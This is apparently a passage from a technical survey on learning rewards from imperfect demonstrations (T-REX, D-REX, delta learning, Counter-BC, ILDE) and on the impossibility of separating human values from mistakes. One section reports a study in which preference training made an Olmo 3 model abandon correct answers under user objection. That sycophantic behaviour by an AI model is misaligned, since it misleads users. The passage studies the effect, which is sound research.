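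Machine judges also make mistakes. *TREND* (2025) reports that vision-language models, AI systems that take in both images and text, can give wrong labels up to 40% of the time. Its remedy includes a few expert demonstrations, so it again relies on the skilled demonstrator that rankings were meant to replace.

People may also be unable to rank demonstrations of similar quality. *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers judges who can tell an expert's demonstration from a non-expert's but can't separate two experts or two non-experts. For each pair, the judge puts one demonstration on a "better" pile and the other on a "worse" pile, guessing when unable to tell. If 20% of all demonstrations come from experts, the better pile ends up 36% expert and the worse pile 4%. Subtracting twice the behaviour in the worse pile from three times the behaviour in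 the better pile leaves only expert behaviour, because 3 × 36% − 2 × 4% = 100%. The learner then imitates the expert, so the method removes non-expert behaviour from mixed data but doesn't help the learner surpass the best demonstrator.

Sometimes there is no ranking to learn from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks. A ranking method can't use these differences, although a learner could gain a lot by combining what each demonstrator knows. Kim and colleagues also prove that, even when a ranking exists, a T-REX-style estimate can keep a fixed error on datasets where their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

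In their alternative, someone sets a numerical limit on how far below optimal each demonstrator might be, instead of ranking the demonstrators. The learner discards every reward function under which any demonstrator would be worse than the limit set for that demonstrator. The remaining reward functions are the candidates.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the maximum under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04. Under maximum entropy IRL, a standard method related to the Boltzmann model, it dropped only from 0.56 to 0.55. They left the ranking method out of the comparison because it did worse than both and needs an ordering that these demonstrators don't have. They concede that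 in practice nobody may know how suboptimal each demonstrator is, in which case the designer has to tune that number.

### Rankings that nobody has to write down

T-REX is still in use. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies it to records of AI agents doing business tasks, some of them expert and some not. But the setup of the 2019 experiments, with a dozen demonstrations and a new reward network for every game, is dated. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 looks for orderings in data that people produce anyway.

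Corrections are one source of ranked demonstrations. When somebody takes over from a robot, their path only has to be better than what the robot was about to do. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used this idea to turn 876 corrections by 120 people into ranked pairs. They also ranked earlier moments above later ones in the run-up to each correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour gets worse until the person steps in. Pairs based on the correction itself were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and pairs based on the run-up were good for predicting when people would step in. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't test whether a robot that acts on the learned values behaves better.

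Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, worked on a far larger scale. They gathered more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robots and from people, including many failed attempts, and trained one reward model to work across tasks. They generated the comparisons without asking anyone to judge:

- a successful demonstration ranks above a failed attempt at the same task
- a video of the requested task ranks above a video of a different task
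- a video running forwards ranks above the same video with a part rewound.

The model also learned to estimate progress, from 0 at the start of a successful demonstration to 1 at the end. Liang and colleagues tested how well its scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model trained on progress alone got 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64. When a robot arm practised for up to 45 minutes with the model's scores as its reward, its success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when it used the best competing reward model.

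This shows a robot improving on its own starting point, not on its demonstrators. The progress labels also assume that a successful demonstrator moves steadily towards the goal, so a pause or a detour counts as progress. *TimeRewarder* (2025) relies on a similar idea when it learns a reward from the time between two frames of an expert video. Both methods therefore reintroduce part of the assumption that the demonstrator acts well.

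*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) repairs a weakness in T-REX's snippet rule, which favours rewards that rise with time. That makes little sense in a contest where a team can fall behind. The paper uses capture-the-flag to explain the problem. Suppose a team loses one game 0–1 and another 0–5. The rule can rank the final minute of the first game, when the team is behind, above the opening minute of the second, when nobody has scored.

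Crowley and colleagues compare whole games instead, keeping only every fortieth moment to save computation. They discard pairs whose ranking contradicts the final score. They also require the end of a won game to be worth more than the start of any game, and the end of a lost game to be worth less than the start of any game. The resulting reward followed the true score much more closely than a reward from D-REX, a successor to T-REX that makes its own rankings. However, they had to supply the score, and they had not yet trained a team on the learned reward. The robot boats they raced on the Charles River used a policy cloned from human players, which won one game, lost one and drew one.

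*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticizes T-REX for finishing its reward function before reinforcement learning begins, because the new policy then reaches states that appear in none of the demonstrations. The paper proposes continuing to update the scoring model with data from the policy during training.

### Preferring weak answers to weaker ones

Language models provide the clearest recent evidence for the idea behind T-REX. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn from pairs of answers when both are worse than its own. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

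In their simplest experiment, a small Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference brought the number down to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

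Copying moved the model towards the examples, and the ranking moved it far past them, as T-REX's argument predicts. The experiment treated more headings as better, so 81 headings counted as a success. No reader would want an answer with that many, but a preference for three headings over two doesn't show how many are too many.

The same approach improved general ability. Geng and colleagues started with an early version of the open model Tülu 3 that averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks. Training it to prefer the answers of a model that averaged 45.8 over those of one that averaged 34.3 raised its average to 59.3. With a somewhat stronger pair, it reached 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much larger models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0.

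Geng and colleagues treated the larger model's answer in each of these pairs as the better one, without anyone ranking the answers. This matched GPT-4o's judgment 80.5% of the time. Gains grew with the difference in quality between the paired answers until it reached about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse, and in both, the preferred answers came from a very large model and the rejected ones from another large model.

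They also proved a version of the result for a simple type of classifier. Each classifier is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer its arrow points to the correct direction. Write a for the cosine of the angle between the two, so that a = 1 is perfect. Take a stronger teacher with a = 0.3 and a weaker one with a = 0.1. Both are poor, but subtracting the weaker arrow from the stronger one leaves an arrow that points 0.2 of the way in the correct direction, plus some sideways error. The useful part of the training signal for a student with cosine s is

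(0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − s²)

This comes to 0.15 for a student at s = 0.5 and 0.04 for one at s = 0.9, so the same pair of teachers helps less as the student gets better. The sideways error does little harm unless it lines up with the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, the two rarely line up if the teachers' errors are random rather than systematic, so that they point in unrelated directions, and if training stops before the student absorbs them.

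Developers soon adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports that imitating a certain set of answers no longer helped the model. Pairing those answers with even worse ones made them useful again.

### What else a ranking teaches

Suppose the beginner's faster go-kart laps were also louder. A reward for engine noise would explain the ranking as well as a reward for speed, and a learner couldn't tell from those three laps whether the driver cared about speed or noise.

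Something like this happened with the Olmo 3 data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. In about half of the training pairs, the preferred answer came from one large model and the rejected answer from one very small model. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection.

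Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. With the preferences reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. Yet Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user. The student seems to have learned the difference between the two models from many small traces in ordinary answers. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone caused less than half of the increase, so in this case training on the ranking passed on the better demonstrator's flaw more strongly than copying did.

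Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much such a side effect can predict. If the preferred model shows some irrelevant feature in a fraction p of its answers, and the rejected model in a fraction q, then a guesser who sees only that feature picks the preferred answer with probability

½ + ½ · |p − q|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, counting bullet points gives the right label 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

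In Curci and colleagues' experiments, data from a single pair of models did much worse than Geng and colleagues' results would suggest. They trained several small models on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, and all the small models improved on average. With answers from one fixed pair, half of the small models got worse, and the rest stayed the same or improved much less. A small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points from the mixed data and lost 0.1 on average from single pairs.

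Using more models to write the answers, still ranked by model size and without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained. In a mixed set, the answer with more bullet points ranks higher in some pairs and lower in others, so bullet points predict the label poorly. Mixing doesn't help when an irrelevant feature is correlated with quality across all the models. If stronger models generally write longer answers, a learner can still conclude that longer is better, however many models are used.

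## Surpassing the demonstrator without human rankings

A learner can use a ranking of demonstrations to tell what counts as improvement. Several methods use unranked demonstrations instead, and each replaces the ranking with another assumption. The accuracy required of the result depends on how good the demonstrator is.

### How much room the demonstrator must leave

A learner with only a rough idea of the goal can still beat a bad demonstrator. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator's average return if

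J* − J_D > m + 2e / (1 − γ)

- J* is the highest return any policy could get and J_D is the demonstrator's average, so the left-hand side is the room for improvement.
- m is the policy mismatch. The theorem treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. For each feature, it compares the total the learner's policy collects with the total the best possible policy collects, and m is the largest difference.
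- e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state.
- γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for a little less with each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, an endless stream of rewards of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The right-hand side is the largest possible gap between the learner's performance and the best policy's. At each step, the learned reward could be e too high for the learner's state and e too low for the state the best policy would be in, for a combined error of 2e. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights over infinitely many steps sum to 100, so these errors add up to at most 200e.

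A reward error of 0.01 therefore requires a gap of more than 2, and an error of 0.1 requires a gap of more than 20, before adding any mismatch. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can return more than 100. A driver who averages 70 leaves a gap of 30, and a learner whose reward is wrong by up to 0.1 is certain to do better if the mismatch is below 10. A driver who averages 99 leaves a gap of 1, so the same learned reward does not guarantee an improvement. A guarantee would require an error below 0.005 at every state, even with no mismatch.

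The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner can beat an expert without meeting it. It is pessimistic because it uses the error at the worst state, even if neither policy often visits that state. It also counts an error of 0.1 in the same direction at every state in full, although such an error wouldn't change which policy is best. The bigger practical problem is that nobody can check the condition without the true reward.

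Comparing trajectories reduces the error in the learned reward. Under some simplifying assumptions, Brown and colleagues show that each correct comparison of a random pair rules out about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons rule out about 99% of them. But ranking random pairs correctly requires knowing the true reward. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), instead ranks trajectories by how much noise was added to the policy that produced them, treating those with less noise as better.

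### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX has four steps:

1. Behavioural cloning turns the unranked demonstrations into a policy.
2. The program runs this policy with increasing amounts of noise. At a noise level of 25%, a random action replaces the policy's choice a quarter of the time.
3. The program ranks the runs by noise level, with the noisiest at the bottom.
4. T-REX's procedure learns a reward from this ranking, and reinforcement learning maximises it.

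For each video game, ten demonstrations and five noise levels gave 100 ranked runs. The idea is that the demonstrator was probably trying to achieve whatever disappears as the noise grows, while anything that stays the same at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

Brown and colleagues support this with a simple model. Suppose the cloned policy picks the best action with probability β in every state, and noise replaces a fraction ε of its actions. If there are many possible actions, a random one is almost always wrong, so the share of wrong actions is

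1 − β(1 − ε)

With β = 0.6, the policy makes mistakes 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time at half noise and nearly always at full noise. In tests on seven games and two simulated robots, performance also fell fairly steadily as noise rose.

D-REX fails when random actions are better than the demonstrator's. In the earlier two-option example, a clone of the person who habitually picks the worse option, B, averages 0.2 a day, while picking at random averages 0.5. Noise improves the behaviour, but D-REX ranks the noisy runs lower, so it learns to prefer B and picks it every day. If the person has only lapses of attention and picks A 6 times in 10, noise lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.5, and D-REX correctly learns to prefer A. In this example, D-REX therefore succeeds and fails in the same cases as Boltzmann inference.

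Brown and colleagues require only that the demonstrations be better than random behaviour overall, so the demonstrator can still have individual bad habits. A driver might keep the car on the road but brake in the middle of every bend. Random pedalling and steering would disrupt both patterns, so the learned reward could favour the braking as well as staying on the road.

The demonstrators in the experiments were again partly trained programs, not people. D-REX beat the best demonstration in 8 of 9 tasks, although, as with T-REX, each result is the best of three training runs. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah it scored 973 against 188. The seven games gave these scores:

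| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The last column comes from Brown and colleagues' check on whether D-REX had merely learned to stay alive. It had learned more than that, since it did better than an agent rewarded only for survival in every game but Pong. But the survival agent, which used no demonstrations, still beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. Beating a weak demonstrator at these games is therefore only modest evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's goal.

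In Pong, D-REX did worse than the cloned policy it started from, which averaged 8.6. The demonstrator was already winning on average and scored 14 out of a possible 21 in its best game. A demonstrator that good leaves less room for error in the learned reward, but Brown and colleagues don't test whether this explains the failure.

D-REX also needed some help from its designers because the learner sometimes sat at a game's start screen and collected a small reward for doing nothing. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of complete inactivity for each game and ranking them last. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky tasks.

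D-REX uses only the order of the runs, so it learns that 50% noise is worse than 25% but not how much worse. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) instead estimates how performance falls as noise rises and fits the reward to that relationship. The method assumes an S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters, according to *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023). With such a curve, performance can stay high under a little noise, then drop sharply and level off. Self-supervised reward regression beat D-REX by 87.5% on average across three robot tasks.

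This method still relies on noise to produce examples of bad behaviour. A follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), points out that moving backwards can earn less reward than moving at random, so noise alone may never produce examples of the worst behaviour.

### Knowing which direction is better

An older method replaces the ranking with knowledge about the task. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) assumes that the designer can list the features that matter and knows whether more of each is good or bad, but doesn't need to know how much each one matters.

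Later work improved on a method that matches the demonstrator's average total for every feature. If the return is a weighted sum of these totals, a learner that closely matches all of them also closely matches the demonstrator's return, whatever the weights. The learner therefore does about as well as the demonstrator, but can't do much better.

Syed and Schapire set up a game instead. The learner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the feature weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. Suppose a driver scores 5 for comfort and 6 for punctuality, and more of each is better. One available policy scores 7 and 8, and another scores 10 and 5. Against the second, the opponent puts all the weight on punctuality and the learner loses by 1. Against the first, the learner is ahead by 2 under any weights that sum to 1, so it picks the first. In general,

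learner's return ≥ demonstrator's return + v* − ε

Here v* is the lead the learner can guarantee under the worst possible weights (2 in this example), and ε is an error that shrinks with more demonstrations and computation. In each round, the algorithm shifts weight towards the features where the learner lags furthest behind the demonstrator, then computes a good policy for the new weights. The final policy is to pick one of the rounds at random and follow that round's policy throughout.

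The lead v* is never negative, so the learner should do at least about as well as the demonstrator. It is positive only if some policy, or random mixture of policies, beats the demonstrator on every feature. Syed and Schapire note that a designer who doesn't know whether each feature is good or bad can list it twice, once as good and once as bad. No policy can beat the demonstrator on both a feature and its opposite, so v* is then zero. The guaranteed improvement therefore comes entirely from knowing which features are good and which are bad. The method also works without a demonstrator, when it finds the policy with the best worst-case return.

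The learner can do worse than the demonstrator if the designer is wrong about whether a feature is good or bad. For example, if the designer lists speed as good but it makes the passenger carsick, the learner may drive faster than the demonstrator and make the ride worse.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) also relies on features with known signs, but it treats the demonstrator as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for good enough. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, a novice may be happy with any landing that isn't a crash. A person's standards can also change with practice or fatigue, so a single fixed reward may not fit all the demonstrations.

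The designer lists costs, such as distance from the landing pad and rate of spin, and the learner tries to beat the demonstrations on every cost by a margin. For each cost, the penalty for falling short is

max(0, α · (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

where α sets the size of the margin. With α = 1, suppose the demonstrator lands 3 metres from the pad. A learner that lands 2.5 metres away gets a penalty of 0.5, and one that lands within 2 metres gets none. If the penalty is zero for every cost, the learner has beaten that demonstration on all of them. Anyone who judges by a positively weighted sum of these costs and accepted the demonstration would then also accept the learner's attempt. The learner doesn't need to know the weights or where the person draws the line. Demonstrations that it already beats by the margin add nothing to the penalty, so the worst ones stop influencing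 training.

Shah and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander with demonstrations from non-expert human players. One version of their method averaged 193 points, more than the players' average of 173 but less than the 303 of their best landing. The other four versions scored 6 or less, and cloning, T-REX and the other methods they compared with their own all scored below zero.

Results on a pole-balancing task show how a policy can score highly and still be unacceptable to the demonstrator. T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly, but it moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had. A demonstrator who cared about sideways movement might reject that policy. Focused satisficing guards against this only if the designer includes sideways movement in the list of measures it uses.

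### Competent people held back by their controls

Sometimes the demonstrator knows exactly what to do and the equipment gets in the way, as it did for the operators who tried to carry loose tomatoes with a robot. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, study a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The person has to move the arm sideways, then forwards, then down, although the robot could do all three at once. A robot that copies these actions is as slow as the joystick. (A later section considers what happens when a learner is wrong about the options a person had.)

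Li and colleagues assume that the demonstrator pursues the right goal and does as well as the controls allow. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, learns from the states the demonstrator passed through and does not use the demonstrator's actions.

The first method uses a goal-proximity reward. A neural network learns to give each state in a demonstration the value δ^n, where n is the number of steps left in the demonstration. With δ = 0.95, the final state is worth 1, a state 10 steps earlier is worth 0.60 and a state 30 steps earlier is worth 0.21. The robot's reward for a move is the resulting increase in value. An earlier version trained the network to give a value of zero to the states the robot visited during its own practice, which discouraged shortcuts because they pass through states that no demonstration contains.

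The second part tests which of the network's value estimates for the robot's own states are reliable. For each state, the program runs the network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time. If the estimates vary less than they do for the most uncertain state in the demonstrations, the program treats the state's value as reliable.

The third part is interpolation. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path at a state 30 steps from the goal and, four steps later, reaches another reliable state 10 steps from the goal. The program treats the three states in between as 25, 20 and 15 steps away, which gives them values of 0.28, 0.36 and 0.46. The robot now earns a reward at every step of the shortcut. Early in training, the program usually replaces the interpolated values with zero, and it uses them more as training goes on. When Li and colleagues removed this precaution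 in one task, the robot relied on bad estimates and failed to learn.

In a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right and needed 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally, so it could finish in 24. LfCD-GRIP averaged about 25 steps, while every other method needed more than 32. Interpolation mattered less in a maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only gently. The demonstrator averaged 264 steps, the earlier goal-proximity method 113 and LfCD-GRIP 103, so most of the improvement came from ignoring the demonstrator's actions rather than from what LfCD-GRIP added.

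On a real robot arm, a policy cloned from joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up a cube, while LfCD-GRIP took 12. Li and colleagues describe this as ten times faster, but it is closer to eight. They also tried self-supervised reward regression, which failed on constrained demonstrations in a simulated pushing task.

Li and colleagues say that their method needs a task with a clear end state. The method also assumes that the controls cause every detour. In the grid, the demonstrator went along the top row and down the right-hand column, while LfCD-GRIP cut across the middle. The demonstration would have looked the same if the demonstrator had been avoiding a rug in the middle to keep it clean.

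### Correcting small errors in the data

All the methods so far, apart from plain cloning, normally train in the environment or use a model of it. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) uses only the recorded demonstrations. It treats each recorded action as the action the person intended plus an error. Its method, Counter-BC, treats every action within a chosen distance Δ of the recorded one as an action the person might have meant, then looks for a policy that confidently picks one such action in each state. With Δ = 0 this is ordinary behavioural cloning. If Δ is large enough to include every action, any policy that always does the same thing in the same state will fit, however bad it is.

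Twenty people each used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes, and sometimes missed the puck. Policies trained with Counter-BC on their pooled data hit the puck more often, and took less time per hit, than policies trained with plain behavior cloning or two other methods designed for imperfect demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey compared the methods only with one another, so the study doesn't show whether the robot played better than the people who taught it.

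Counter-BC is suited to errors that make a person's actions inconsistent. If every player hits the puck slightly to the left of centre, the demonstrations are consistent, and the simplest explanation is that the players meant to hit it there. Choosing Δ is also difficult. Sagheb and Losey recommend starting with a small value, because one much larger than the real errors can make the robot perform worse than plain cloning.

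### Rewarding novelty

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, encourage the learner to leave the demonstrated path without first working out where the demonstrator was going. Their method, ILDE, adds together three rewards:

- an imitation reward for behaviour that a discriminator can't tell from the demonstrator's
- a curiosity reward for reaching states that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly
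- an exploration bonus for states unlike the others in the learner's recent experience.

ILDE was tested on six Atari games. A skilled program played each game until it lost its first life, and ILDE saw only a tenth of that recording. ILDE outscored this demonstrator in all six games, with an average score 5.33 times as high. The ratio ranged from 1.1 in StarGunner to about 11 in Q*bert.

Removing the imitation reward lowered the average score only to 4.71 times the demonstrator's, while removing the curiosity reward lowered it to 0.64 times. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeking new states, not from more accurate imitation. Seeking new states works in many video games because a player who does well keeps reaching new screens.

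Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the task rewards novelty, and that it succeeded partly because its tasks fit this assumption. The gains were smaller on simulated robots. Rewarding novelty could also encourage mistakes, such as a robot dropping the loose tomatoes it is carrying.

### What each method assumes instead

None of these methods assumes that the demonstrator performs optimally, but each makes another assumption about the demonstrator or the task.

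| Method | Assumption that replaces "the human is best" | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| D-REX | Replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones makes behaviour worse | The demonstrator has a habit that is worse than acting at random |
| Self-supervised reward regression | Performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise rises | Noise improves the behaviour, or performance falls in some other pattern |
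| Syed and Schapire's game | The designer knows which features matter and whether more of each is good | A feature is missing, or its sign is wrong or changes with the situation |
| Focused satisficing | The demonstrations were acceptable, and the designer's list covers every cost the demonstrator cares about | The demonstrator cares about something that isn't on the list |
| LfCD-GRIP | The demonstrator heads for the right goal, and only the controls make the route slow | A detour was deliberate, or the task has no clear end state |
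| Counter-BC | The intended action is close to the recorded one, and the intended policy is consistent | Errors repeat in the same direction, or the designer sets Δ too high |
| ILDE | Reaching new states usually counts as progress | New states are useless or harmful |

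## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from values

Each method for surpassing an unranked demonstrator relies on an assumption that the demonstrations can't confirm. There is a strong argument that neither more data nor a better algorithm can make such assumptions unnecessary, because any behaviour is consistent with any goal.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano imagines a researcher with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because real researchers have limited computing power and a small sample of behaviour. He considers even this version far from solved, and thinks it is still very hard when the person is imaginary and makes simple decisions in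 a toy world.

Machine learning normally selects models by how well they predict, but a perfectly accurate model of a chess player reproduces the player's blunders along with the good moves. To play better on the player's behalf, a machine also needs an error model, which determines which moves to discard as mistakes. The player's moves are the same whichever of them count as mistakes, so predictive accuracy can't select the error model. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

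Christiano doubts that anyone can write down a good model of human error. The usual models add random noise to otherwise sensible choices, whereas human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled search for what the brain optimises might well find "reproductive success", which is not what most people want a machine to help them with. He expects a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour.

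### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, put the problem into mathematics. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains everything about how the person turns wants into actions, including skill, foresight, habits and biases. If π is the person's policy, an explanation of the person is any pair for which

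p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then p(R) = π for every R.

This description is consistent with the person's behaviour, even though nobody would describe a real person this way. More observation can't rule it out, because π already specifies what the person does in every situation.

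Researchers had long known of milder ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward, for instance, is harmless because it changes neither the best policy nor the order of the person's preferences. Other ambiguities shrink when a researcher watches an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity is not harmless, and watching the person in more environments does not resolve it.

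### One losing move, three explanations

Suppose a chess player has three moves. A quiet rook move wins, exchanging queens leads to a draw, and capturing a pawn with her queen lets her opponent take the queen and win the game. She captures the pawn.

| | She wants to win and made a mistake | She wants to lose and played well | She wants to make exactly this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | −1 for a win, 0 for a draw, 1 for a loss | 1 for the capture, 0 for any other move |
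| Planner | Picks the move that looks best for her goal, judging only by the pieces left on the board after it | Foresees the rest of the game and picks the best move for her goal | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| Predicted move | The capture | The capture | The capture |
| What a machine maximising the reward would play | The rook move | The capture | The capture |

The obvious response is to look at her other games. If she usually plays sensibly and wins more often than not, she isn't behaving like someone who wants to lose and foresees everything.

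However, the theory that she wants to lose can fit her play if we assume a different planner. Suppose she judges positions by the pieces on the board, as before, but picks the move that looks worst for her goal. The move that looks worst for losing looks best for winning, so she plays exactly like an ordinary short-sighted player who wants to win. On this account, her wins are mistakes, and losing the queen was a lucky success.

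The theory that she wants exactly the moves she makes is even easier to extend. It assigns a reward of 1 to whatever move she would play in each position, so under this theory she never makes a mistake.

All three explanations now predict every move she will ever play, so we can't use her record to choose between them. But a machine acting on her behalf would try to win under one explanation, try to lose under another, and copy her under the third.

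### How costly a wrong explanation can be

A policy's regret under a given reward function is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy a machine might follow has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

Suppose that returns range from −10 to 10 under the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, so the largest possible regret is 20. A machine whose policy returns 4 has a regret of 6. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the machine's return becomes −4 while the best possible is still 10, so its regret is 14. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. Both reward functions fit the person's behaviour, so watching the person can't rule out a regret of at least 10.

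This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't mean large errors are likely. It matters only if every reward function remains plausible, and nobody seriously thinks that a player who has studied openings for twenty years wants to lose. It is harder to say what justifies that confidence if her moves don't.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists routinely choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and the theory that the chess player picks whatever looks worst for her goal seems contrived. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a later version of the paper, argues that choosing the simplest explanation still doesn't separate mistakes from values. It measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

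Any explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Three absurd explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, come close to this minimum because each adds only a few lines:

- The person wants nothing and simply follows the policy.
- The person wants to do whatever the policy dictates, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid whatever the policy dictates, and always does what they want least.

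A reasonable explanation of people's behaviour seems to need more information than the policy that describes it. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, a bias called anchoring, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already covers what people pay, but a reasonable explanation must also specify how much of each price is a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational and that centuries of work have produced no simple recipe. The conjecture could be wrong if the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour computes plans from goals. In that case, the reasonable explanation could be as short as any, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because they have to contain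 it.

Reversed explanations are harder to rule out. If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, so does the pair with both reversed, which differs by only a couple of minus signs. There is no reason to expect the shorter of the two versions to be the right one, since "minimise" takes no more code than "maximise". A simplicity rule that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit would still favour the shorter version, by about 1,000 to 1 if the difference were 10 bits.

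Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the explanation that the person wants nothing is still close to the simplest. Looking only for the simplest reward function makes matters worse, because no reward function is simpler than one that is zero everywhere.

### Adding assumptions about people

These results rule out learning a reward from behaviour only when nothing is assumed about the person. People infer each other's goals all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions, because they are needed to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

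In their example, a spelling bee contestant asked to spell "normative" begins "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. A learner without assumptions would treat this as just more behaviour to explain. If the learner assumes that signs of embarrassment mean somebody has failed at something they wanted to do, it can infer that he wanted to spell the word correctly. A preference for simple explanations then helps, because it is simpler to suppose that embarrassment means much the same thing each time. But a designer would also have to stop the learner from trying to minimise embarrassment itself, which it could do by keeping people away from spelling bees.

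Successful inference from biased behaviour already depends on such assumptions. In their study of the walker drawn in by a donut shop, Evans and colleagues considered six planners, none of which worked against its own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that inferring rewards works well when the list of candidate planners is that short. Even then, some of the results left open whether the person's choices were very noisy or the person didn't foresee temptation.

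Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares their method with IRL. Both methods assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and in both, many reward functions can explain the same choices. The assumption can still be useful. The paper describes a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how travellers weigh distance against traffic, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

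Consistent with this, Christiano concedes that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. A later section covers the practical harm of a wrong error model and attempts to learn people's biases from data.

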